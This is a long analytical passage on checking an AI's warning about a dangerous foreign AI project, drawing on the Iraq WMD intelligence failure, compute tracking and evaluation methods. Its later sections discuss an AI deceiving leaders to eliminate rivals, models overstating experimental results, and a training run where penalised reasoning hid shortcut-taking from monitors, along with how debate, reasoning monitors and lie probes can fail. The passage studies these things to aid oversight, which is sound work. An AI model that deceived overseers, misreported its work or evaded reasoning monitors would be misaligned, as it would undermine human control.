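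The commission thought that the daily briefings for the president and other senior officials were even more misleading. These were short articles with attention-grabbing headlines, some more alarming than the articles themselves. Repeated reports from a few sources made it look as if there were many. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer was often another article, which made the subject seem even more important to the other recipients. Officials sometimes received a report that Iraq had weapons but not the later information that cast doubt on it. A leader who asks an AI about a worrying rival every morning could become more certain in the same way, even if the AI received no new evidence.

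### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away, so the government could compare the estimate with their findings. According to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, the inspectors reported before the invasion that they had found no evidence of stockpiles or revived weapons programmes. But they could not account for some of Iraq's old chemical and biological weapons.

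The inspectors had more definite answers on the nuclear claims. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear inspections, concluded that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets. It also examined documents that seemed to record Niger selling uranium to Iraq. The US embassy in Rome had received copies in October 2002, and State Department analysts had soon doubted them. But the CIA had not tried to authenticate them by January 2003, when President Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA saw immediately that the documents were forgeries. The letterheads and signatures were wrong, and one document described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

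None of this stopped the invasion. One reason is that many analysts had decided in advance how to interpret a failed search. In a memo to a senior policymaker, the CIA said that "years of fruitless searches" in earlier inspections showed the mobile laboratories were well hidden. This reasoning is flawed, because a failed search should never make anyone more confident that the weapons exist. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that the weapons exist, and thinks that inspectors would have an 80 per cent chance of finding them if they did. If the inspectors find nothing, the analyst should now be only 64 per cent sure. An analyst who thinks Iraq hides things so well that the inspectors' chance is 5 per cent should still be about 90 per cent sure, because the inspections would then hardly test whether the weapons exist.

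The inspectors also had the harder task, because they could show that a tube fitted a rocket but not that nothing was hidden anywhere in Iraq. The American government held that Iraq had to prove it had no banned weapons, and gaps in Iraq's records sustained the suspicion. More time might not have closed every gap, because even the Survey Group, working in an occupied country, could not establish what had happened to hundreds of old chemical munitions.

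The inspectors wanted more time. On 7 March 2003 their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, but the invasion began less than two weeks later. It is doubtful that any finding could have stopped it by then. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* quotes an account in which the public campaign for war began before the October 2002 estimate was written. A senior intelligence officer for the region told the WMD Commission that the analysts preparing the estimate were increasingly convinced that war was inevitable.

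### Did the intelligence cause the war?

The WMD Commission could not answer this question, because Bush had not authorized it to study how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) called the result "half a report" and objected that the commissioners had not questioned the president or vice-president. Britain's Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, could examine ministers' decisions. It concluded that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that people should have challenged the flawed intelligence behind its policy. The Butler review (2004) was milder, finding that the government's public dossier went to the limits of the available intelligence but not beyond them.

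On one reading, leaders acted on a weak warning because it suited them. The political scientist James Pfiffner argues that senior officials accepted the intelligence agencies' conclusions uncritically when they supported the policy, and challenged, pressured or bypassed the agencies when they did not. He quotes Robert Jervis, a scholar of intelligence failures, who remarked that policymakers need very good intelligence and say they want it, but often do not want it. This reading fits the account quoted by Duck of Minerva, in which neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate at the time, and only six senators looked at it before voting on the war.

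Paul Pillar, who coordinated American intelligence on the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, thinks the warning mattered much less. In an article reported by the Arizona Daily Star, he wrote that the intelligence was flawed but "was not what led to the war". According to a passage quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006), he was in charge of all the agencies' assessments of Iraq, but no policymaker in the administration asked him for one until a year into the war. His best argument seems to be that many people who believed Iraq had weapons wanted to contain and inspect it instead of invading. As the WMD Commission noted, other major intelligence services made the same mistake, and some of their governments opposed the war.

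The leaders may also have shaped the warning. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) notes that some critics blame White House pressure for the inflated threat. Three Democratic senators alleged in 2004 that officials had pressed analysts to revise their judgements, partly by giving them the same task repeatedly. The analysts who worked on Iraq's weapons all told the WMD Commission that political pressure had not changed their conclusions. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar objected that investigators had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had coerced them, when the influence is nearly always subtler. For example, a draft that suits the policy gets through review more easily because managers want to avoid giving policymakers unwelcome news. But he suspected that without such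 influence, the weapons judgements would have differed mainly in emphasis and caveats.

The Carnegie Endowment asked why the same managers and methods had produced more cautious estimates from 1998 to 2001. New evidence explains some of the change. Analysts raised their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, when Curveball began talking, and the tubes appeared in 2001. But they sharply raised their chemical estimate only in 2002, based on the truck photographs. By then, they were assuming the worst because American soldiers might soon face whatever Iraq had. After the war, two CIA analysts who pressed their managers to correct the record had to leave their unit. This happened a year after the estimate was written, so it cannot explain the estimate, but it suggests that dissent was risky there.

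Pillar's evidence makes it hard to argue that the estimate caused the war, though the administration might have struggled to win support for an invasion if the agencies had admitted how little they knew. The case is good evidence that a government will accept a weak warning without enough checking when it suits the people in charge. It is much weaker evidence on whether a warning can persuade reluctant leaders to act. Pillar doubted that it can. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Americans do not do "expensive, risky things just based on warning". His example was Hurricane Katrina, before which the government saved money on New Orleans' flood defences despite many predictions of disaster. It then found $60 billion once the city had flooded.

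### How far the comparison carries

The head of government in the opening case would depend on one source whose reasoning is hard to inspect, as the CIA depended on Curveball. The company that owns the AI would stand between the leader and the AI, and would have its own interest in the answer. The warning could also go unchecked if the company assumes that the intelligence services will check the AI's claims and the services assume that the company has checked its AI. Technical detail would be even weaker evidence than it was in 2002, because a capable AI can describe a plausible laboratory whether or not one exists.

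The AI could inherit its assumptions from the reports it reads. If the analysts who wrote them already distrust the rival, the AI may repeat their suspicion and leaders may mistake it for an independent finding. Asking a second AI would not help much if it had read the same files. The WMD Commission gives shared sources as one reason so many Western intelligence services agreed about Iraq. The services had exchanged reports without revealing the sources, so several of them could unknowingly rely on the same person and seem to confirm one another. A check is independent if its errors would have a different cause, as when the IAEA examined the Niger documents directly.

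Dissent could disappear more completely behind an AI's warning than it did in 2002. The Energy and State Department analysts could insist on recording their objections, and investigators could find those analysts afterwards. An AI might weigh a strong counterargument, reject it and report a single figure, leaving leaders unaware that the counterargument existed.

In other respects the leaders would be better placed than those in 2002. The head of government's advisers could question the AI at any hour, test it on past cases where the answer is known, or give a fresh copy the same evidence with the rival's name removed. None of this would have been possible with Curveball, a reluctant asylum seeker who was in another country's custody and out of reach for four years.

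The AI's warning would be harder to check, though, because it is mostly a forecast. Whether Iraq had the weapons in 2002 was a question of fact, and a search eventually settled it. Iraq had also used chemical weapons and lied about them, so suspicion was reasonable before any new report arrived. A foreign AI project may have no such record.

Leaders who would rather not act could make the opposite mistake from 2002 and demand more proof than anyone can gather in five months. The memory of Iraq might encourage this, as it did when governments weighed warnings about Syria in 2007 and Ukraine in 2022.

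## Checking the facts about the rival project

The leaders in the opening case can learn a good deal about the foreign project without relying on the AI that accused it. They can photograph its data centres from space without the rival's consent, but they can test its unreleased AI only if somebody gives them access or steals a copy. The evidence that needs the least cooperation mostly shows how much computing power the project has, and is little help in judging whether its AI is safe.

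### Counting computers from outside

Large AI systems run on thousands of specialised chips, which give off a lot of heat. The cooling equipment is big enough to see from space, and the research group Epoch AI uses it to track data centres around the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia that houses AI chips owned by the Chinese company Huawei. The analysts concluded that the first building was running in June 2025, because it looked finished and coloured streaks in the image suggested some cooling fans were turning. In March 2026 a crane still stood over another building and no vapour rose from its cooling towers, so they did not count that one as running until May.

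They estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, then its computing capacity from that power and the chips it probably uses. By August 2026 Horinger had about 170 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. In a separate report that November, Epoch AI put this capacity at about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

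Images like these can test the warning's claims about capability and timing. Epoch AI expected one more Horinger building to open in December 2026, raising the site's total to the computing power of 104,000 H100 chips, and the next to open only in early 2028. If the AI's forecast assumed that the site would double in size within five months, leaders would have good reason to doubt it. The images are less useful for judging whether an attack would prevent the catastrophe. They show where the buildings are, but an engineer could carry a copy of the AI away on a portable drive. At one byte per parameter (the numbers that encode its behaviour), an AI with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte.

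Chip sales provide a second estimate, with different sources of error. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Official records omit smuggled chips, and in an earlier issue Stewart (2026) described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia. Import records also omit the chips that Huawei makes itself, but analysts can set limits on how many there are. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, its output in 2028 would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

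None of this shows what the owners do with their chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require suppliers to identify their buyers.

### Why computing power is a weak guide

A low chip count may not be reassuring, because dangerous AI may not need an enormous number of chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities, and that public estimates of the computing used to train Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. The company trained most of the models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

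Horinger's chips have a combined peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. At a quarter of that speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. So Horinger, with 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, could do as much computing in a month as went into most of the year's Claude models. To match those models, it would also need algorithms as good as Anthropic's, which satellite images cannot show.

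Computing power matters more for finding better algorithms, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A single run of 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million at $2 an hour for an H100, so most of the money must go on other things, such as experiments and serving customers.

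Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. In this model, a rival with equal labour but only 7 per cent of the research computing would progress about 30 per cent as fast. This is a serious handicap, though smaller than the gap in computing, and a rival that stole the algorithms would avoid much of it.

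### What the rival publishes and what people reveal

Many Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the models and get direct evidence of what they can do. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Researchers can also look for signs of misalignment in a published model and read the accompanying papers to see how its makers trained it.

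The system in the warning would probably be unreleased, though, and a company's internal models can be well ahead of its public ones. In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each model predicts unfamiliar text before further training turns it into an assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Outsiders could see this only because OpenAI chose to publish the figures. The figures are also an incomplete guide to capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, largely because of the later training.

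A defector or whistleblower from the project could describe its unpublished methods, and few other sources could give outsiders evidence on whether those methods are unsafe. Engineers would also know the training schedule and where any copies are. Investigators can check some of what they reveal against other evidence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compares a leaked transcript of remarks by the Chinese company's founder with technical papers and supply-chain data. The transcript attracted attention because its claims were so specific, but as with Curveball, technical plausibility would not prove them true.

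Intelligence services could go further by intercepting the project's messages or stealing its test results. If they stole the rival's AI, scientists could test it directly, although the rival might since have trained a newer one. Stolen evidence could help check every claim except perhaps the scale of the disaster. But if the AI that gave the warning has already read that evidence, leaders should not treat it as independent confirmation.

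### Letting an evaluator in

In 2026 the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, with some fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the evaluators saw internal data on training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. A foreign government would struggle to get any of this information without such access.

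METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The internal models make it untenable to argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue this. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

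Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The evaluators had the right to disclose the removal and whether their conclusions depended on the missing material.

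Without that material, outsiders have continued to disagree. Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up, because Anthropic would also have expanded its research computing. A comment in the blogger's collection *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from the same advance in training. Publishing everything might not end the disagreement, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

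The private evidence did change what METR could say about Anthropic's own claims. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

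An evaluator admitted to the rival project could test whether its AI is dangerously capable and look for signs that it is unsafe. METR did both for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The report examined whether the AI systems had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm inside the companies. Each company could then decide which parts of its private evidence METR published.

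All four companies are American, and all volunteered. A foreign project accused of heading for catastrophe would have much more reason to mislead its visitors. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. Even with full cooperation, a study as long as the one at Anthropic would take half of the five months.

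### What agreed inspections could add

An inspection agreement would give inspectors rights that a project hosting them voluntarily could withhold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the technical methods still need to be built, or tested against someone determined to cheat.

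Inspectors could already visit the sites a country declares, count the chips, read the power meters and interview the staff. They would find it much harder to confirm what a chip is computing without also seeing the owner's secrets, and would need the new devices for that. New chips would take longest to introduce, because companies need years to design them and the old ones stay in use. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows at the same rate, and every new chip has the security features from some date onwards, older chips will still provide 40 per cent of the world's capacity after one year and 16 per cent after two.

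That would leave many chips unmonitored. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s working at a quarter of their peak speed could reach that limit in a little over three weeks. It would need roughly 1 per cent of Horinger's power, and satellites would probably miss it. As in Iraq, inspectors could not show that nothing was hidden elsewhere.

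backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking computing power, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be big enough to be dangerous, if they are not already. Someone pointed out in reply that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more computing power.

Another option is to limit what the computing produces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of pretraining loss until they are better at understanding and monitoring their systems. But a developer could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict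 ordinary text badly, so it would appear to respect the limit.

None of these schemes could be ready within the five months, so the most leaders could hope for is probably a single visit by evaluators both sides accept. The evaluators might find out what the AI can do and when the next training run is due, and the rival might agree to postpone that run while they work.

### Repeating the rival's methods

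If the rival refuses, outside researchers can still test the claim that its methods will make its AI unsafe. They can train a small model using what they know of those methods and see whether the predicted fault appears. Before they start, the AI that gave the warning should have to specify the fault, what size of model will show it, and how often it will appear. The researchers also need to train a second model by ordinary methods, because a fault that appears in both models would not be specific to the rival's methods. The check would not be independent if the AI that gave the warning ran the experiment or judged the results.

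Suppose leaders start with the 80 per cent probability that the illustrative warning gave for this claim. Suppose also that the fault would appear in a small model 60 per cent of the time if the methods are unsafe, and 10 per cent of the time if they are safe. The probability then rises to 96 per cent if the researchers find the fault and falls to 64 per cent if they do not. With the other four claims still at 80 per cent each, the chance that all five are true moves from 33 per cent to either 39 or 26 per cent. Even a successful reproduction would therefore do little to justify an air strike, because it would not test the claims about the date, the damage and the remedy.

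The biggest weakness of the test is scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many training methods work very differently in small models, and some that help large models do nothing for small ones or even harm them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments with about 10^15 operations, it made training about 6 times as efficient as an older design did. With 10^17 operations the gain was 28-fold, and researchers extrapolated a gain of about 91-fold at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. These figures measure efficiency, but a safety fault could also grow with scale. For instance, a model too weak to understand that people are testing it cannot show whether a stronger one would behave well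 only during tests.

Cryptographers face a similar problem when they attack deliberately weakened versions of a cipher to learn how secure the full one is. According to Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*, Anthropic's Mythos model found an attack 200 to 1,000 times faster than the previous best on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The full cipher remained safe to use. Likewise, a fault in a small copy of the rival's AI would be a reason to examine the large one more closely, but it would not show that the large one has the same fault.

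The researchers may also be wrong about which methods the rival uses, since it is least likely to publish its newest ones. They could reduce the problem of scale by training a bigger copy, but a copy as large as the original could be just as dangerous.

### A finding that experts can confirm directly

AI companies have already brought governments one kind of alarming discovery that experts can check without trusting the AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced the AES result and an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone with the code can see whether it recovers secret keys and signs messages with them. The AES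 attack takes more work to check because, although a computer can verify a formal proof, human experts still have to make sure it proves the right statement.

A more serious disclosure followed in December. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they exist whatever the motives of the companies or of the AI that found them.

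The public could not check this, because the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. But they had shown the government enough for it to act. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Eight large technology companies urged organisations to switch "as soon as possible", the head of the internet company Cloudflare confirmed that officials had briefed him, and British officials confirmed that the discovery existed. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the conversion of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

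Officials still confused people about how serious the problem was. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries part of "a significant threat" on the same day that three federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets, and that the government and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people.

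It also helped that the recommended response was fairly easy to accept. It didn't require attacking anyone, and governments already wanted to replace the old cryptography because future quantum computers may break it. The work would therefore not be wasted even if the new findings turned out to be wrong.

The AI in the opening case could offer comparable evidence for part of its warning. It might give researchers a training recipe that reliably produces the fault, or show them a flaw in safety software that the rival is known to use. It could not offer such evidence for the date or scale of the catastrophe, so the leaders would have to judge how far to trust the AI on those points.

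## Checking the AI that gives the warning

An AI trying to get its rivals removed would give the same warning as an honest one. It could name the same project and date and cite the same chip orders. The company in the opening case believes its AI is safe after months of testing, but a misaligned AI could have passed the same tests.

Even a small chance that the AI is working against its rivals can greatly weaken its warning. In the earlier illustration, a flagged project had a 27 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the AI is working against its rivals and would flag any project it was asked about. Leaders should then expect it to flag 91 per cent of dangerous projects instead of 90, and 14.5 per cent of safe ones instead of 5. The chance that a flagged project is dangerous falls to about 11 per cent. If leaders can reduce the chance that the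 AI is working against its rivals to 1 per cent, the chance that a flagged project is dangerous rises to about 24 per cent.

### Mistake, bias and deception

A false warning can have three causes. The AI may be mistaken, perhaps because the files it read were wrong. It may be biased, meaning its training or its owner's interests skew its answers without any intent on its part. Or it may be deceiving the leaders by telling them something it does not believe in order to get a result.

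An AI that gives a warning may be mistaken, biased or deceptive, and each fault needs a different check. A long record of forecasts can expose an AI that is often mistaken. To test for bias, someone can change the names in a question and see whether the answer changes too. Deception is the hardest to find, since a deceptive AI can forecast accurately and answer consistently, then lie on the one question that matters. Even a deceptive AI may be right about the foreign project, so its claims are worth checking whatever its motives.

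Different causes of a false AI report can look alike from outside. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but their write-ups overstated the results. The models may have misread their data, learned during training to report success, or knowingly exaggerated. Epoch AI could spot the overstatement because it had measured the gains. The leaders in the opening case would have no such measurement to check the AI's report against.

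### What a forecasting record can show

An obvious test is whether the AI's earlier forecasts came true. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They also look at calibration, which is good if events given an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time.

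AI systems now do very well on such measures. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and conflict statistics, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on those in May. Others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, which makes them more like a warning about a rival project. Cassi AI's system, which searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models, became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

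Other forecasters dispute how much this proves. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compares improving AI systems with human forecasts it collected only once, in 2024. The Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) criticizes the benchmark for giving forecasters the current market price with each market question. By 11 August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than a program that simply copied that price would have, and none had reliably beaten it.

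No market sets a price on whether a secret foreign project will lose control of its AI, so the AI in the opening case would have no market forecast to copy. Some evidence also suggests that people still forecast better than AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals beat bots in contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus in four successive quarters up to mid-2025, three times by margins too large to put down to chance. The Metaculus leaderboard still showed the professionals ahead of individual bots when the article appeared.

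Testing the AI on past cases is hard because its training data may include the outcomes. For example, the data almost certainly includes reports that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets. Telling the AI to ignore the outcomes does not solve this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research in which models told to ignore later events still forecast differently from models that were never trained on them. Intelligence services could instead test the AI on old cases that never became public, or on events that have not happened yet.

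The most useful questions would be about the rival project itself. The AI could forecast when the project's next building will start operating, when its next model will come out and how well that model will do on a particular test. Some of these forecasts could be checked well within the five months, and a series of badly wrong ones would count against the warning.

Leaders would also want to know whether the AI is more reliable when it sounds more confident. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested this on football matches. The models' probabilities were broadly calibrated, and their most confident forecasts picked the right result 73.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for their least confident ones. But *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence was a noisier guide to its errors than an estimate from a small second model trained to correct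 its forecasts. Training the second model takes many questions with known answers, which don't exist for AI catastrophes.

A good record therefore shows mainly that the AI is competent at questions people can score, and does little to rule out deception.

### Changing the names

Bias is easier to test. The leaders' staff could prepare several versions of the file behind the warning, including one with different wording, one with the two countries swapped, and one that attributes the same facts to the AI's own developer. They would give each version to several copies of the AI that had not seen the other versions, because answers vary from run to run. If the AI gave the foreign project a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe and its own developer's project 30 per cent, the name alone would account for the difference of 40 percentage points, and at least one of the figures would be wrong.

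A developer that has hidden accidents deserves more suspicion than one that has reported them, so the staff should write that history into the file before they remove the developer's name. They also need to remove details the AI could use to identify the developer, such as an unusual chip order. An AI that judges projects consistently, whoever runs them, could still be wrong about all of them in the same way.

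There is some evidence that models overrate the answers of related models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used some models to mark the answers of others. The markers overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. A marker that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the wrong answer as correct, so this can happen without any deliberate favoritism. In the same way, the AI in the opening case could overlook a fault in its developer's next system because it has the fault itself.

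An AI can also judge the danger correctly but be biased about what to do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied this kind of bias with the company Scale AI. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave models 400 expert-written scenarios and compared the models' recommended actions. The later published version covered eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

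In CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 chose escalation, while the Claude, GPT, Mistral and larger Llama models chose de-escalation. CSIS thinks the differences probably come from the models' training data and fine-tuning. All eight models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. If American and Chinese leaders had asked the same model about the same crisis, the Americans would therefore have been more likely to get the more aggressive advice. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warns that such recommendations can sound confident despite this bias.

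Companies have since replaced all these models, and current ones may have different leanings. The finding still gives leaders a reason to ask for the assessment and the recommendation separately. If the AI advises Washington to bomb a Chinese data centre, US officials could give a fresh copy the same facts with the countries swapped and ask what Beijing should do. If the copy recommends talks, the AI's advice depends on which country it is advising.

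### Inventing safe and dangerous projects

A blind test can partly make up for the lack of real projects known to be dangerous. Researchers write files on fictional projects, some with a serious fault in their methods and some without, and mix them with the real file. The AI assesses them all, and the people who record its answers don't know which files describe dangerous projects.

Such a test needs files on many safe projects. To be 95 per cent confident that the AI flags fewer than 5 per cent of them, the researchers would need about 59 files and no false alarms. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, they would need about 299. The AI could read that many in a day, but people would struggle to write so many convincing files in time. If another AI wrote them, it might include exactly the warning signs that the AI under test already looks for.

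The AI's answers are graded against the researchers' opinion, so a high score shows that the AI agrees with them about what danger looks like, and they could be wrong. The files would not include a project that is dangerous in a way nobody has thought of.

The test also depends on the AI treating invented projects as it treats real ones. An honest AI would do so even if it noticed that the files were fictional, but a deceptive AI that noticed might answer truthfully about them and lie about the real rival project. A capable enough AI can defeat honesty tests in general, so a pass is less reassuring the more capable the AI is.

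### Debate and looking inside the model

AI researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Here, one AI would argue to a panel of human judges that the rival project is dangerous, and another would argue that it is safe. Both could see all the evidence and attack each other's claims. The judges might be unable to assess the whole case, but the debaters would have a reason to point them to the document or calculation it depends on. In 2002, a debater arguing that Iraq's tubes were for rockets would have had good reason to ask for the Italian rocket's specifications, which the CIA had decided not to get.

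Debate works only if exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. That is plausible for a dispute about the dimensions of a tube, but much less plausible for one about how an unfinished AI will behave next spring. If both debaters believe the same false report, neither will challenge it. Two copies of a deceiving AI might not argue in earnest, and the judges might side with the more persuasive speaker.

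Another approach is to read the pages of reasoning that many models write before they answer, where a model planning to mislead people might reveal its plan. This can fail if training penalises what the model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during training, while terms associated with them became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

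In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Where the penalty did affect the reasoning, it had evidently taught the model to stop mentioning them, and a reader who saw only the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour was improving. Dragan and Popa (2026) use this example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The leaders in the opening case should ask whether their company's training ever penalised what its model wrote in its reasoning, even by accident.

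A good answer would not settle the matter. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to have more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Outsiders did not know this when it came out because the test that measures it did not exist yet.

Researchers can also examine the AI's internal activity. In one method, they record this activity while the AI makes statements they know to be true or false, and train a simple program to tell the two apart. They then run the program while the AI repeats its warning. A clear sign of lying would be a strong reason not to act on the warning. Finding no such sign would be weaker evidence that the AI is being honest, because the researchers trained the program on lies they could recognise, and a more elaborate deception may look different inside the AI. The method would also miss honest mistakes and most bias,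 since in those cases the AI believes what it is telling the leaders.

Outside evaluators should run all these tests and report directly to the government, because the company that owns the AI has a stake in the result.

### What a second opinion is worth

Leaders who doubt one AI will probably ask another. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes.

After one flag, the odds that the project is dangerous are 0.018 to 0.049, because out of 1,000 projects the AI flags 18 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones. Suppose a second AI has the same error rates and also flags the project. If its errors are fully independent, it will flag 90 per cent of those 18 dangerous projects and only 5 per cent of the 49 safe ones. If it instead repeats half of the first AI's false alarms, about 24.5 safe projects remain under suspicion:

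| Second AI | Dangerous projects still flagged | Safe projects still flagged | Chance that the project is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Fully independent | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% |
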